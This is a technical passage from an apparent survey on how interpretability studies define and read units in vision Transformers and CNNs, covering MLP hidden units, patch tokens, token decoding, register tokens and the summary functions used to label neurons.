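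Position embeddings can make a hidden unit's activation depend on a patch's location, much as padding does in a CNN, but the effect doesn't have to start from the border. ViT-B/16 learns a separate vector for each of its 196 patch positions, so the effect can follow any pattern over the grid. For example, a hidden unit could respond to the top row of patches in every image. If the test images are mostly landscapes, that unit would look like a sky detector.

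Nguyen and colleagues report that position information persists in neurons at higher layers, but they judge this by eye from their visualisations. They also cite earlier work in which ViTs handled images with shuffled patches better than CNNs did. That result limits how much the predicted class can depend on patch arrangement, but individual hidden units could still depend on position, because later layers could combine them into a stable prediction.

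A heat map has to leave out a unit's value at the class token. That value hardly affects an average over all tokens, but it may be the maximum, in which case the image's score is a value that does not appear in the heat map.

In the last block's MLP, a hidden unit affects the prediction only through its value at the class token, because the classifier uses only this token and no later attention step brings it information from the patches. Setting the unit to zero at all 196 patches would therefore leave every class score unchanged. Training on class labels also adjusts the unit's weights only through its value at the class token.

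A map of such a unit over the patches shows responses that have no effect on the class, though it may still look sensible because the unit's weights can pick out similar content in patch tokens. Kwon and colleagues trace concepts through all twelve blocks of their ViT, so this caveat applies to the image regions they crop for neurons in the last block. It does not apply to ResNet-50, which computes class scores from an average over every position of its last stage, or to a ViT that averages its patch tokens before classifying.

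### Where in the block to read

A researcher who wants "the hidden dimensions" of a ViT block can record them at several points. The sizes below are for ViT-B/16.

| Reading point | Values per token | How one value arises |
|---|---|---|
| Patch embedding | 768 | One 16 × 16 filter applied to the pixels of one patch |
| Queries, keys and values | 768 of each | One row of weights applied to the normalised token |
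| MLP hidden layer, before GELU | 3,072 | One row of weights applied to the normalised token |
| MLP hidden layer, after GELU | 3,072 | GELU of the value before it |
| MLP output | 768 | A weighted sum of all 3,072 hidden units |
| Block output (residual stream) | 768 | The starting value plus every addition so far |

Attention computes a query, a key and a value vector from each token. It multiplies one token's query by another token's key, dimension by dimension, and sums the products. The sum determines how much weight the second token's value gets when attention averages the values for the first token.

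Weight sharing alone gives a researcher no reason to prefer one of these reading points over another. The linear maps that produce queries, keys and values are also 1 × 1 convolutions, as is the second linear map of the MLP, so each of their output dimensions has an activation map in the same sense as an MLP hidden unit.

Transformer units are most comparable to CNN units at the patch embedding, where each unit is an ordinary convolutional filter. Nguyen and colleagues visualise a filter by multiplying it with each patch, pixel by pixel, and placing the products where the patches were. They find that filter 714 highlights elephants and fishes, while filter 732 highlights dogs and cats. They conclude that these 16 × 16 filters can respond to many types of object, unlike the small early filters of a CNN.

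The pictures are weak evidence for this. Multiplying a photograph by a filter pixel by pixel can leave an elephant visible whatever the filter's weights are. A filter whose weights are all 1 would reproduce the photograph perfectly and seem to bring out every object in it. The neuron's value is the sum of the products, a single number per patch, and a weighted sum of 768 colour values is unlikely to identify an elephant.

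### Why many studies read the feed-forward layer

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Influential Neuron Path in Vision Transformers*, define a neuron as Kwon and colleagues do, as the activation of the output of the MLP's first linear layer. They look for the chain of neurons, one in each block, that together most influence the predicted class. Their formulas index each neuron by its block and its number within the block, but not by token, so a neuron corresponds to a column of the array rather than a single entry.

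Both groups justify the choice with research on language models, which describes the feed-forward layer as a kind of memory. The idea follows from the layer's structure. If v(k) is the vector of weights through which hidden unit k feeds the second linear map, then, apart from a bias, the MLP's output at token t is

Σ h(k, t) · v(k),

summed over all hidden units k. Each unit compares the token with a stored pattern, its row of weights w(k), and adds the vector v(k) to the token in proportion to the match. Attention does something similar when it compares a query with keys and adds up values. The difference is that the MLP's patterns and vectors are fixed after training, while attention computes its keys and values afresh from each image.

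In the example, let v be (0.5, 1). The unit's value is 4 at the bottom-right token, so it adds (2, 4) there. At the top-left token its value is 0.84, so it adds (0.42, 0.84). An MLP hidden unit therefore has its own input pattern and output effect. A dimension of the MLP's output has neither in this sense, because it mixes contributions from all 3,072 hidden units. A dimension of the residual stream mixes contributions from every block so far, and whether such dimensions are individually meaningful is a separate dispute.

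Wang and colleagues present the step from language to vision as a reasonable hypothesis, and their experiments support it to a degree. In ViT-B/16, they chose one hidden unit per block for each image, 12 out of 36,864, and set these to zero. Accuracy fell by 2.40%, whereas removing the most active unit in each block raised it by 0.07%. So a few feed-forward units can matter a great deal for an image, though they are not necessarily the most active ones. The experiment did not compare feed-forward units with units read at other points in the network, and Wang and colleagues list an extension to the whole Transformer block as future work.

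Wang and colleagues also compared a ViT-B/16 trained on labelled images with MAE-B/16, a network of nearly the same structure that had first learned to fill in masked patches. They scored individual hidden units by their influence on the prediction and found that the distribution of high-scoring units over the twelve blocks was almost inverted between the two networks. As with the AlexNet channels whose concepts changed after retraining, "unit 17 of block 5" has a definite meaning only within one set of trained weights.

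"The output of the first linear layer", taken literally, is the value before GELU. Kwon and colleagues use much the same words to describe where they read activations, but they list whole blocks as the analysed layers. Setting a unit to zero has the same effect before or after GELU, because GELU turns 0 into 0. The position does matter for other interventions, such as doubling the values of selected units, which Wang and colleagues also do. If the value before GELU is 1, doubling it before GELU gives an output of 1.95, while doubling the output of GELU gives 1.68. For a value of −1, the results are −0.05 and −0.32. Repeating such an experiment therefore requires knowing whether the values were changed before or after GELU.

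### Feed-forward units against queries, keys and values

Ghiasi, Kazemi and colleagues (2022) compared reading points more directly in *What do Vision Transformers Learn?* They started from an image of noise and changed its pixels step by step to raise the activation of a chosen unit, the technique that *Feature Visualization* had applied to CNNs. This produced pictures with recognisable content for units in the feed-forward layer, but patterns people could not interpret for queries, keys and values. Ghiasi and colleagues link the difference to the number of dimensions, since the feed-forward layer is much wider than the attention vectors.

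Another possible reason follows from the arithmetic of attention. Queries and keys affect the network only through their dot products. If a head has the query (1, 0) and the key (0.6, 0.8), the product is 1 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 = 0.6. Rotating both vectors by 90 degrees gives (0, 1) and (−0.8, 0.6), and the product is still 0.6. One could therefore change a head's weights to apply the same rotation to all its queries and keys, and the network's outputs would stay exactly the same, even though the first dimension of this query would change from 1 to 0. The values can also be rotated without changing the outputs, because a second linear map can undo the rotation.

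The MLP hidden layer cannot be rotated freely, because GELU acts on each dimension separately. Rotating the hidden values before GELU would generally change the result in a way the next linear map could not undo. The architecture therefore makes the hidden units a preferred set of axes, which it does not do for queries, keys or values. This makes it more plausible that a single hidden unit has its own role, but does not prove it, because a unit can be a distinct part of the computation and still respond to several unrelated things.

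The visual comparison is also limited because it depends on whether people recognise anything in a synthetic image made to drive a unit to an extreme. A dimension that gives no recognisable image could still respond to a nameable concept in ordinary photographs. The result is a reason to look at feed-forward units first, but it doesn't establish that attention vectors contain no concepts.

### Labelling the output of the encoder

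Other studies take their neurons from the end of the network instead. *CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022) labels neurons using CLIP, a model that scores how well a text fits an image. In CNNs, it uses "neuron" for a channel. In a ViT-B/16, its neurons are the 768 output dimensions of the "encoder" module, which contains the stack of Transformer blocks. These are the same dimensions that *LINE* uses.

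This reading point is practical because the classifier computes each class score as a weighted sum of the 768 values at the class token, so every dimension has a known weight for every class. The same is true of the 2,048 averaged channels at the end of ResNet-50. An MLP hidden unit in an early block, by contrast, affects the class scores only through the blocks that follow.

But only the class token's entries have this advantage, because the prediction uses them. A label based on an average over the patches describes a number that the prediction doesn't use. "Dimension 300 of the encoder output" could mean either number, so a label needs to state the token rule (class token or patch average) as well as the dimension.

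Oikarinen and Weng found that, of these neurons, the ones their method ranked as most interpretable tended to respond to places, such as kitchens or highways, although the network had learned to classify objects. These examples do not show how common place detectors are among the 768 dimensions. The preference for places may come from where the neurons are read, since a vector at the end of the network can summarise the whole scene. Oikarinen and Weng did not label feed-forward units in the same model, which would show whether the preference comes from the reading point or from the network itself.

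*Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (Dreyer, Berend and colleagues, 2025) defines a neuron as a whole channel or hidden dimension, so that the definition fits both convolutional networks and Transformers. SemanticLens describes each neuron by the images that activate it most, and represents those images as vectors in a second model so that users can search the neurons by text. In both convolutional layers and Transformer blocks, Dreyer and colleagues average a neuron's activations over the positions to get one value per image, so they don't use position to choose the images.

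Position matters again when they crop those images to the relevant part, and their procedure differs between CNNs and ViTs. For a CNN, they trace the channel's strongest activation back through the layers to the pixels that contributed to it. This method was not available for ViTs, so they enlarge the map of token activations to the size of the image and use it as a heat map. The CNN crop shows pixels that, according to the tracing method, caused the response, while the ViT crop shows where the responding token sits. If attention has brought the evidence to that token from elsewhere in the image, the crop can miss it, and the description built from these crops will be about the wrong part of the image.

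### Every entry as a neuron

Some researchers apply the narrow sense of "neuron" to Transformers as well. Nguyen and colleagues give each neuron two indices, one for the patch and one for the dimension. They call all the neurons of one patch its embedding, and treat the neurons that share a dimension as a column belonging to one filter. This suits their aim of comparing what the same dimension carries at a dog's patch, at a background patch and at the class token.

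Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment*, need the narrow sense for a different reason. They compare the internal organisation of brains and artificial networks by treating each neuron as a point whose coordinates are its responses to a set of stimuli, so neurons with similar responses lie close together. This method requires a list of neurons, but they write that a ViT has no "canonical neuron axis". They define one by analogy with CNNs, treating hidden dimensions as channels and tokens as the neurons within a channel. Each token-dimension pair then counts as a neuron, which gives up to 197 × 768 = 151,296 candidates.

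From these they keep 2,000, about 1.3%, with a rule based on maximum activation. The broad and narrow definitions can lead to very different samples. If ten dimensions had high values at every token, they would supply 1,970 of the 2,000 entries under the narrow definition, and the other 758 dimensions would hardly appear. Under the broad definition, the same ten dimensions would be ten neurons out of 768. A cluster of similar neurons under the narrow definition might consist of one dimension at many neighbouring tokens, so its meaning depends on how neurons are counted.

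Bertram and colleagues use a ViT to show that their method can run on a Transformer, and their mapping is adequate for that purpose. They make no claim about how neurons in a ViT are really organised. Their remark about the missing axis describes the residual stream better than the MLP, where GELU marks out individual units.

When the method needs a time axis, as it does for brain recordings, Bertram and colleagues mention two options. One is to run a sequence of video frames through a single block, and the other is to treat successive layers as moments in time. Under the second option, dimension 300 after block 4 and dimension 300 after block 5 count as the same neuron at two moments. This makes sense in the residual stream, because each block adds to the existing value. It would not make sense for MLP hidden units, because hidden unit 300 in block 4 and hidden unit 300 in block 5 have separate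 weights and share only their number.

### Gated feed-forward layers

Some newer image Transformers, such as the largest model in the DINOv2 family, replace the standard MLP with a gated one. Each hidden unit then has two rows of weights. Leaving out biases, its value is

h(k, t) = SiLU( Σ g(k, d) · z(d, t) ) × Σ u(k, d) · z(d, t),

where g and u are the two rows. SiLU is another smooth relative of ReLU, with a minimum of about −0.28. The first factor is the gate, which determines how much of the second factor passes.

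Every token uses the same two rows, so the 1 × 1 identity still holds and the unit still has an activation map. But the map no longer shows how well each token matches a single pattern. For example, the gate's row could be the earlier weights (1, −2) and the other row (1, −4).

| Patch | Gate after SiLU | Second factor | Unit's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 0.73 | −1 | −0.73 |
| Top right | −0.27 | −3 | 0.81 |
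| Bottom left | −0.07 | −8 | 0.58 |
| Bottom right | 3.93 | 4 | 15.71 |

The top-left patch has a more open gate than the top-right patch but a lower final value. At the top right, two negative factors multiply to give a positive value. A gated unit can also take large negative values when the gate is open and the second factor is strongly negative, whereas a unit after GELU never falls below −0.17. A researcher who labels a gated unit using only the images with the highest values may therefore miss a second pattern in the images at the negative end.

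A gated layer has three weight matrices, while the standard MLP has two, so designers often reduce the number of hidden units by a third to keep the number of weights the same. For tokens of 768 dimensions, that means 2,048 hidden units instead of 3,072.

"The output of the first linear layer" also becomes ambiguous, because some programs compute both factors with one combined linear map, which would have 4,096 outputs in this case. Read literally, the definition that Kwon and colleagues and Wang and colleagues use would count each gate and each second factor as a separate neuron. The product is the better counterpart of a standard hidden unit, because the next linear map receives it and multiplies it by v(k).

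## The patch representation as a unit

A patch representation is a row of a layer's activation array, while a channel or hidden dimension is a column. To illustrate what each can represent, suppose a layer has four positions and three channels, and researchers have already labelled the channels "snow", "sky" and "person".

| Position | Snow | Sky | Person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 0 | 5 | 0 |
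| Top right | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| Bottom left | 6 | 0 | 3 |
| Bottom right | 5 | 0 | 0 |

The first column supports the statement "the snow detector responds at the bottom left and bottom right". The third row supports the statement "the bottom left contains snow and a person".

The row (6, 0, 3) can be interpreted only because its columns have labels. A row also belongs to a single image. A channel applies the same weights to every image, so its label carries over to the next one, but the bottom-left patch of the next image has a different vector. Explaining rows therefore requires a further step to find patterns shared by many of them.

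Rows have the advantage of not requiring each concept to have its own column, which is why Kim and colleagues choose them. Single neurons are often polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated concepts, and a concept may correspond to a combination of channels, which the whole vector preserves. *Decompose the Model* (Kim, Han and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper from the same group, goes further and states that such a vector "ensures monosemanticity", capturing a single coherent concept.

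That claim is hard to reconcile with the group's own procedure, which rewrites each vector as a weighted sum of several "concept vectors". The sparsity figures in the 2026 paper imply about 11 concept vectors per position in an early block of ResNet-50 and about 105 in the last block. A patch representation is better described as a mixture of concept vectors, which have to be identified.

### Tracing a vector back to pixels

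Kim and colleagues call a patch representation a pointwise feature vector. They pair each vector with an instance-specific effective receptive field (iERF), a map of how much each pixel in a particular image contributed to that vector. An ordinary receptive field marks only the pixels that could contribute.

For CNNs, they compute the map with a method called Sharing Ratio Decomposition (SRD). Before the activation function, the vector v(j) at position j is a sum of parts, each of which comes from one position i in the layer below. If p(i, j) is the part from position i, its share is

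μ(i, j) = ( p(i, j) · v(j) ) / ( v(j) · v(j) ),

where the dot multiplies two vectors entry by entry and adds the products. Suppose v(j) is (3, 4), and two positions contribute (4, 4) and (−1, 0). The first has a share of (12 + 16)/25 = 1.12 and the second a share of −3/25 = −0.12. The shares add up to 1, and the negative one marks a position that pulled against the final vector.

The iERF of v(j) is the sum of the iERFs from the layer below, each multiplied by its share. The recursion starts at the input, where each pixel's iERF contains only that pixel.

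The formula weights each channel by its value in v(j). If one channel is at 100 and the other 255 are at 1, the large channel accounts for more than 97% of the total, so the map of "the evidence for this place" mostly shows the evidence for that channel.

Kim and colleagues argue that a vector's share should be defined on the vector as a whole. Many attribution methods instead score each channel separately, and someone then has to combine the scores. In their example, one source position has the channel scores (1, −1) and another has (0.4, 0.4). Adding the scores gives 0 and 0.8, so the second position looks more important. Adding their absolute values gives 2 and 0.8, which reverses the order.

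This argument supports the paper's method for CNNs but not for Transformers. For ViTs, the paper uses AttnLRP, which passes a relevance score backwards through the attention layers channel by channel. To get one number per token, the paper takes the square root of the sum of the squared channel scores. This is another way of combining channels, and in the example it would favour the first position.

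### What the framework's measurements support

One use of the iERFs is to make saliency maps, which show the pixels that support a predicted class. Kim and colleagues weight each iERF in the last layer by its position's contribution to the class and add up the weighted iERFs. They compared the resulting maps with those from 13 other methods on 752 images with object masks. The table gives SRD's best score across its three map resolutions and the best score among the other methods.

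| Measure | VGG-16, SRD | VGG-16, best other | ResNet-50, SRD | ResNet-50, best other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest point lies on the object | 0.948 | 0.945 | 0.953 | 0.946 |
| Share of attribution inside the object | 0.566 | 0.582 | 0.579 | 0.498 |
| Fidelity | 0.206 | 0.199 | 0.142 | 0.135 |
| Change under noise (lower is better) | 0.099 | 0.100 | 0.104 | 0.105 |

Fidelity is the correlation between the attribution given to 200 random pixels and the drop in the class score when those pixels are set to zero. SRD's leads are small, except in the share of attribution inside the object for ResNet-50. No single resolution achieves all of SRD's scores in the table. Its full-resolution maps are the most stable, but their fidelity is 0.069 and 0.082, compared with 0.175 and 0.128 for Grad-CAM, a widely used method that weights channels.

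These tests compare ways of explaining a prediction. They don't show whether it is better to label a row or a column with a concept.

A second experiment bears more directly on where a unit responds and why. Kim and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on the tokens of a CLIP ViT-L/14. A sparse autoencoder rewrites each vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. Some of these directions were active at scattered positions that didn't seem to share any content. One of them, which they named "Despair", was most active at an irrelevant background patch, while its iERF highlighted spilled pills elsewhere in the picture.

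Another direction, in layer 22, also responded at seemingly arbitrary places. It was named "Three" because its iERFs covered three round objects in one image, two dogs and a person in another, and the digit 3 on a ball in a third. Such maps were tested by pasting patches onto a blank image in order of importance and measuring how quickly the direction's activation recovered. Ordering the patches by iERF generally restored the activation faster than ordering them by the direction's activation at each patch.

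These directions illustrate the problem with SemanticLens's ViT crops, which show where a unit is active but not which pixels made it active. In Kim and colleagues' examples, the active location rarely differed from the location of those pixels in early layers, except at the class token, but differed more often in later layers. The directions' names are still people's interpretations of a few striking images, and the insertion test doesn't check these names.

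The framework also needs a set of concept vectors to describe rows. For ResNet-50, Kim and colleagues sampled one vector per image, favouring positions that contributed to the prediction, which gave 50,000 vectors per layer. They grouped these with bisecting k-means, which repeatedly splits a group in two, and used each group's average as a concept vector. Each layer had eight times as many concept vectors as channels. The last stage therefore had 16,384 groups, with an average of about three sampled vectors each, so some of these "concepts" may be little more than individual examples.

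Rewriting a vector in this vocabulary left an error between 37% and 69% of the vector's length in the reported layers. Sparse autoencoders did slightly better in the last block, but in six of the eight layers their error was larger than the original vector, so an all-zero vector would have been closer. A list of the things "contained" at a position can leave out much of what the network represents there.

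### Decoding a patch token with the classification head

Token decoding is a more direct way to examine what a patch representation contains. It applies the classification head, which a ViT normally applies to the class token, to a patch token. If the tokens for patches showing an elephant get higher "elephant" scores than the tokens for surrounding patches, researchers usually conclude that each token describes what is in its own patch.

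The technique comes from language models, where it is known as the logit lens. A language model's output layer normally decodes individual tokens. But the head of most ViT classifiers is trained only on class tokens, so training does not ensure that its predictions for patches are meaningful.

Schaffer, Manor and Michaeli (2026), in *The Explainability Illusion*, tested whether it does. They pass each patch token through the network's final normalisation and its head, and take the score for the correct class. For CLIP and similar models, which have no fixed classes, they compare the projected token with the text "a photo of a" followed by the class name. A token counts as part of the object if more than half of its pixels lie inside the object's mask. Each image then has two numbers:

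S_obj = the mean score of the object tokens,

S_bg = the mean score of the background tokens.

The aligned fraction A is the share of images in which S_obj exceeds S_bg. Schaffer and colleagues call a model aligned if A is at least 66.7%, inverted if A is below 33.3%, and unexplainable otherwise. They computed A on PartImageNet++, a data set of photographs with object masks. The table shows some of their results, with each classifier's accuracy on the same images.

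| Model | A | Regime | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 98.4% | Aligned | 91.2% |
| DeiT-B/16 | 92.2% | Aligned | 95.6% |
| DINOv2-L/14 | 63.5% | Unexplainable | 92.6% |
| ViT-B/16, trained with SAM | 6.4% | Inverted | 92.4% |
| DeiT-S/16 | 1.4% | Inverted | 90.6% |
| CLIP-B/16 | 2.0% | Inverted | – |

Of the 25 classifiers tested, 19 were aligned, two were unexplainable and four were inverted. Architecture doesn't explain the difference. Two ViT-B/16 models were at opposite extremes, one of them trained with SAM, an optimisation method that favours weights for which small changes have little effect on the loss. The small and base versions of DeiT, a family of ViT classifiers, also fell on opposite sides. Accuracy doesn't explain the difference either, since the inverted DeiT-S/16 classifies almost as well as the aligned ViT-B/16.

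All the vision-language models were inverted, with A between 1.5% and 22.5%. The cause might have been their usual training objective, which compares each image with every caption in a batch. Schaffer and colleagues therefore trained a model with SigLIP's objective, which judges each image-caption pair separately. That model was still inverted, though less than the others, with A at 22.5%.

They also checked whether the inverted classifiers merely had longer token vectors on objects, which would make negative scores more negative. Measuring only the angle between a token and the class's weight vector gave nearly the same fractions. In DeiT-S/16, object tokens on average pointed away from their own class's weight vector, with a mean cosine of −0.23, compared with −0.02 for background tokens.

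A middle value of A can mask differences between groups of images. For example, in the last layer of DINOv2-L/14, images of animals were unexplainable and other images were aligned. One layer earlier, the animal images were inverted and the others were unexplainable. The value of A also depends only on the sign of the difference in each image, so a difference of 0.01 has the same effect as a difference of 10.

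### Changing the data and the random seed

Schaffer and colleagues trained small ViTs on artificial images to find out what pushes a model towards one regime. Each image was a 20 × 20 grid of random noise with an 8 × 8 object at a random location. The background noise was independent of the class, so only the object could indicate the class. They varied the ratio of the spread of the object's values to that of the background's, and trained every configuration with three random seeds.

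Classifiers tended to be aligned when the background varied more than the object, and inverted when it varied less. When the two varied about equally, most classifiers were unexplainable. Models trained to match images with paired vectors, as CLIP matches images with text, instead tended to be inverted when either the background or the object varied much more than the other, and aligned when the two varied about equally.

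The task and data did not determine the outcome. In one configuration of the matching task, the three seeds produced an aligned, an inverted and an unexplainable model. Models trained on the same data performed about equally well, so the inverted and unexplainable models were not failures of training. It is less clear whether the pattern carries over to photographs, because natural backgrounds aren't independent noise and often help identify the class.

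### One classifier with three different maps

Schaffer and colleagues also prove that a perfect classifier can have any of the three kinds of map. Their toy image is a row of N numbers. One position, chosen at random, holds an object of class i, whose value has mean μ(i) and variance σ(i)². The others hold background with mean 0 and variance σ². For each position n, define

r(i, n) = exp( z(n)²/2σ² − (z(n) − μ(i))²/2σ(i)² ),

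where z(n) is the number at that position. Up to a constant factor, r(i, n) is how many times more likely this number is under class i than under the background. Since the object could be anywhere, the best possible score for class i is log R(i) plus a constant for the class, where R(i) is the sum of r(i, n) over all positions.

A Transformer with one attention step can compute this exactly:

1. Dimension i of each patch token starts as r(i, n). In the class token it starts at zero.
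2. Attention gives all tokens equal weight and adds α · R(i) to dimension i of every token, where α is a number built into the weights.
3. The head divides by α, takes the logarithm and adds the class constant.

The class token holds α · R(i) after the second step, and dividing by α leaves R(i), so its output is the same for every permitted α. A patch token holds r(i, n) + α · R(i), which becomes r(i, n)/α + R(i) after the division. If r is 6 at the object and 1 at each of two background positions, R is 8, and the values before the logarithm are as follows.

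| α | Class token | Object patch | Each background patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 14 | 9 |
| −2 | 8 | 5 | 7.5 |
| 100 | 8 | 8.06 | 8.01 |

The first model is aligned, the second is inverted, and the third barely separates object from background. All three give the same predictions, so a loss based on those predictions is the same for all of them. The general theorem covers every α > 0 and every α ≤ −1. The aligned and inverted results hold on average over images.

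The proof shows that alignment isn't necessary for good classification, but it doesn't explain why DeiT-S/16 is inverted and DeiT-B/16 is not. The toy model has a single attention step, and its head contains a logarithm that real heads lack. With a linear head, the three regimes and the predicted classes stay the same, but the predicted probabilities are no longer exact.

### What token decoding leaves untested

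An inverted token map reveals little about the map of a single hidden dimension. In the toy model, dimension i of a patch token holds r(i, n) + α · R(i) before the head acts. With α = −2, its value is 6 − 16 = −10 at the object and 1 − 16 = −15 at each background patch. The dimension's activation map therefore still peaks at the object, and it inverts only when the head divides by a negative number.

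In a real ViT-B/16, the decoded score is a sum of 768 dimensions, weighted by values learned for the class token. That sum can be lower on an elephant than around it even when a single dimension, or an MLP hidden unit in an earlier block, peaks on the trunk. Schaffer and colleagues' results are evidence against reading whole patch tokens through the head without first checking the model. They do not establish whether a hidden dimension's map shows where its concept is, which would need a test such as Network Dissection's comparison with labelled pixels.

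### Patch tokens after the last block

The layer from which a researcher reads the patch tokens also matters. If a classifier uses only the class token, the patch tokens after the last block have no effect on its prediction, and neither do the patch values of the last block's MLP hidden units. The gradient of the loss with respect to each of these patch tokens is therefore zero, and their values are by-products of weights that training adjusted for the class token.

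One block earlier, the class token still draws information from the patch tokens through attention, so training does shape their contents. Schaffer and colleagues use this second-to-last layer for such models. For DINOv2, whose classification head also takes the average of the patch tokens, they use the last layer.

When they repeated their test on the unused tokens of the last layer, every model stayed in the same regime. This is plausible, since the residual stream carries earlier contents forward. However, the fraction A rose from 2.0% to 14.3% for CLIP-B/16 and fell from 98.4% to 88.0% for one version of ViT-B/16.

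The final patch tokens of these models can therefore look meaningful, but they are a poor place to label units. A dimension may have its highest values on wheels there, but the training loss did not require those values to correspond to the dimension's value at the class token. The patch tokens of the second-to-last layer are a better choice because they can still affect the output.

### High-norm tokens and registers

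Even in layers that affect the output, some patch tokens don't describe their own patches. *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (Darcet et al., 2023) reports isolated bright spots in attention maps, often on plain background. The tokens at these spots had unusually large norms (vector lengths). In the largest DINOv2 model, most patch tokens had norms below 100, but 2.37% had norms above 150.

These outliers emerged around layer 15 of 40, and only after about a third of training. Among six sizes of DINOv2, only the three largest had them. They tended to occur where a patch closely resembled its neighbours, so the network could discard that patch's details with little loss of information.

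To see what the outliers contain, Darcet and colleagues trained linear models on single tokens. For each image in the classification tests, they picked one outlier or one normal token at random.

| Prediction from one token | Normal token | Outlier token |
|---|---|---|
| Position in the image, accuracy | 41.7% | 22.8% |
| Pixels of its own patch, error | 18.38 | 25.23 |
| ImageNet class, accuracy | 65.8% | 69.0% |
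| Type of aircraft, accuracy | 17.1% | 79.1% |
| Model of car, accuracy | 10.8% | 85.2% |

The high-norm outlier tokens held less information about their own patches and much more about the whole image. Darcet and colleagues concluded that large, well-trained networks reuse uninformative patches to store global information. To fix this, they added a few extra tokens, called registers, which start from learned values and don't correspond to any part of the image. The network can use the registers for storage and discards them at the end. When they retrained three kinds of ViT with registers, the high-norm patch tokens disappeared.

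Jiang and Dravid (2025), in *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, traced the outliers to a small set of neurons that concentrate large activations on a few tokens in models including CLIP and DINOv2. When they moved the activations of these "register neurons" to an extra, untrained token at inference, the maps became cleaner and the results were comparable to those of models trained with registers. This is good evidence that the neurons help to produce the outliers.

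Outlier tokens can mislead a reader of activation maps in two ways. First, if a photograph shows an airliner in a clear sky and the token for a patch of blue stores a summary of the scene, a hidden dimension that carries information about aircraft may peak at that patch. A crop of the patch shows only sky, so the reader may label the dimension "sky". Second, in the residual stream, a token whose vector is ten times as long as the others can have a large value in a dimension that represents nothing in particular. Layer normalisation removes most of this second effect for MLP hidden units, but they still receive the outlier's unusual mix of information.

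A register neuron's label can also be misleading. If the neuron responds mostly on uniform background, "plain background" may describe its activation map accurately but omit that the neuron helps turn those background tokens into storage.

Storage tokens may also explain some of the scattered directions that Kim and colleagues found. They attribute the scatter to attention, which mixes context across the image. But their network was an OpenCLIP ViT-L/14, and Darcet and colleagues saw outliers in OpenCLIP models of that size. A storage token could make a direction such as "Despair" peak on an irrelevant background patch. Comparing the token norms with the activation map would help distinguish the two explanations.

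The number of outliers a study finds depends partly on how it defines them. Darcet and colleagues chose the cut-off of 150 because the norms in their model formed two separate groups. *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (2026) instead defines outliers as the 2% of tokens with the largest norms in each model. That rule is easy to apply across architectures, but it selects 2% of the tokens even in a network whose norms are all similar.

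Adding registers does not determine whether token decoding is aligned. It raised A from 75.6% to 96.8% in the largest DINOv2 model but lowered it from 63.5% to 41.1% in DINOv2-L/14. Removing high-norm tokens can make a patch map less noisy without raising the head's scores on objects above its scores on the background.

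## Reducing an activation map to a number and a concept label

A channel in ResNet-50's last stage has 49 values for each image, and a hidden dimension in ViT-B/16 has 197. Network Dissection compares the whole map with labelled pixels. Most later labelling methods have no pixel labels and compare a unit with words that describe a whole image, so they use a summary function to reduce the map to one number per image. The choice of function can change which images a unit seems to respond to, so it is part of the definition of the neuron.

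### How the mean and the maximum disagree

Suppose a unit's map has 16 positions. In image A, one position has the value 10 and the other 15 are zero. In image B, all 16 positions have the value 1.

| Summary function | Image A | Image B | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.625 | 1 | B |
| Mean of the four highest values | 2.5 | 1 | A |
| Maximum | 10 | 1 | A |

The activations are the same in every row, but the ranking reverses. Averaging the k highest values gives 10/k for A and 1 for B, so A ranks first when k is below 10 and B when k is above 10.

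This reversal can change the label. Suppose a test set has 100 images like A, each showing one small bird, and 100 images like B, each filled with woven cloth. If a method labels the unit from its top 100 images, those images are all birds when ranked by the maximum and all cloth when ranked by the mean, so the method might choose "bird" in the first case and "fabric" in the second. The unit responds strongly to a small bird and weakly to a large area of cloth, and each label describes only one of these responses.

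The mean depends on both the strength of a response and its area. If a unit has the value 8 wherever there is snow and zero elsewhere, a picture with snow at 2 of the 16 positions has a mean of 1, and a picture with snow at 12 has a mean of 6. The maximum is 8 for both. The maximum is therefore more sensitive to small objects, but a single unusual position, such as a padded border or an outlier token, can determine its value.

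Another advantage of the mean is that the mean of a sum of maps equals the sum of their means. If two channels have the values (10, 0) and (0, 10) at two positions, their means are both 5, and the summed map (10, 10) has a mean of 10. Their maxima are both 10, but the summed map's maximum is also 10, not 20. A researcher can therefore compute the mean of any direction from the stored channel means alone, but finding its maximum requires the full maps.

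ResNet-50 averages each channel of its last stage before classifying, so the classifier receives only the mean. A label based on the channel's maximum therefore describes a number that no later layer uses. In earlier stages, the next layer receives the whole map, and the architecture gives no reason to prefer the mean over the maximum or the reverse.

### Class-token values and top patches

In a Transformer, a researcher can also use the unit's value at the class token. This value doesn't summarise the patch map, since the class token has no position in the image. The unit in the example could have a class-token value of 0 for image A and 3 for image B, or the reverse, and a researcher couldn't tell which from the 16 patch values. For a dimension of the encoder's output, the class-token value is the natural counterpart of ResNet-50's channel mean, because the classifier uses it. In the first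 blocks, the class token has had few attention steps to collect information from the patches, so its value may not reflect what the unit responds to in the patches.

*Laying the Foundations for Vision and Multimodal Mechanistic Interpretability & Open Problems* applies a ViT's classification head to every patch of a photograph of a cat sitting in a toilet. The head predicts "cat" for the cat's patches and "toilet" for the toilet's. Schaffer and colleagues showed that such patch predictions are not reliable in every model. But where patches differ in this way, their average mixes the two objects, while their maximum may reflect only one.

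Some methods rank patches instead of images, treating every position in every image as a separate sample. In the example, image A supplies the top patch, with a value of 10, and image B supplies the next 16 patches. Keeping only the highest-valued patch from each image puts the images in the same order as ranking them by maximum activation. Top patches make it easier to see what a CNN channel responds to, but in a Transformer the activation may depend on content outside the patch.

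### CLIP-Dissect step by step

Oikarinen and Weng's CLIP-Dissect is a widely used three-step labelling method that relies on a summary function. It needs a network, a set of probing images and a list of candidate concepts. The images need no labels, and the default list is the 20,000 most common English words.

1. CLIP turns each image i and each concept j into a vector. The dot product of the two vectors becomes the entry P(i, j) of the concept-activation matrix, which has one row per image and one column per concept.
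2. The network processes the same images. For each neuron, a summary function reduces the activation map for each image to one number. The default is the mean over positions.
3. A similarity function compares the neuron's list of numbers with each column of P, and the concept with the highest similarity becomes the label.

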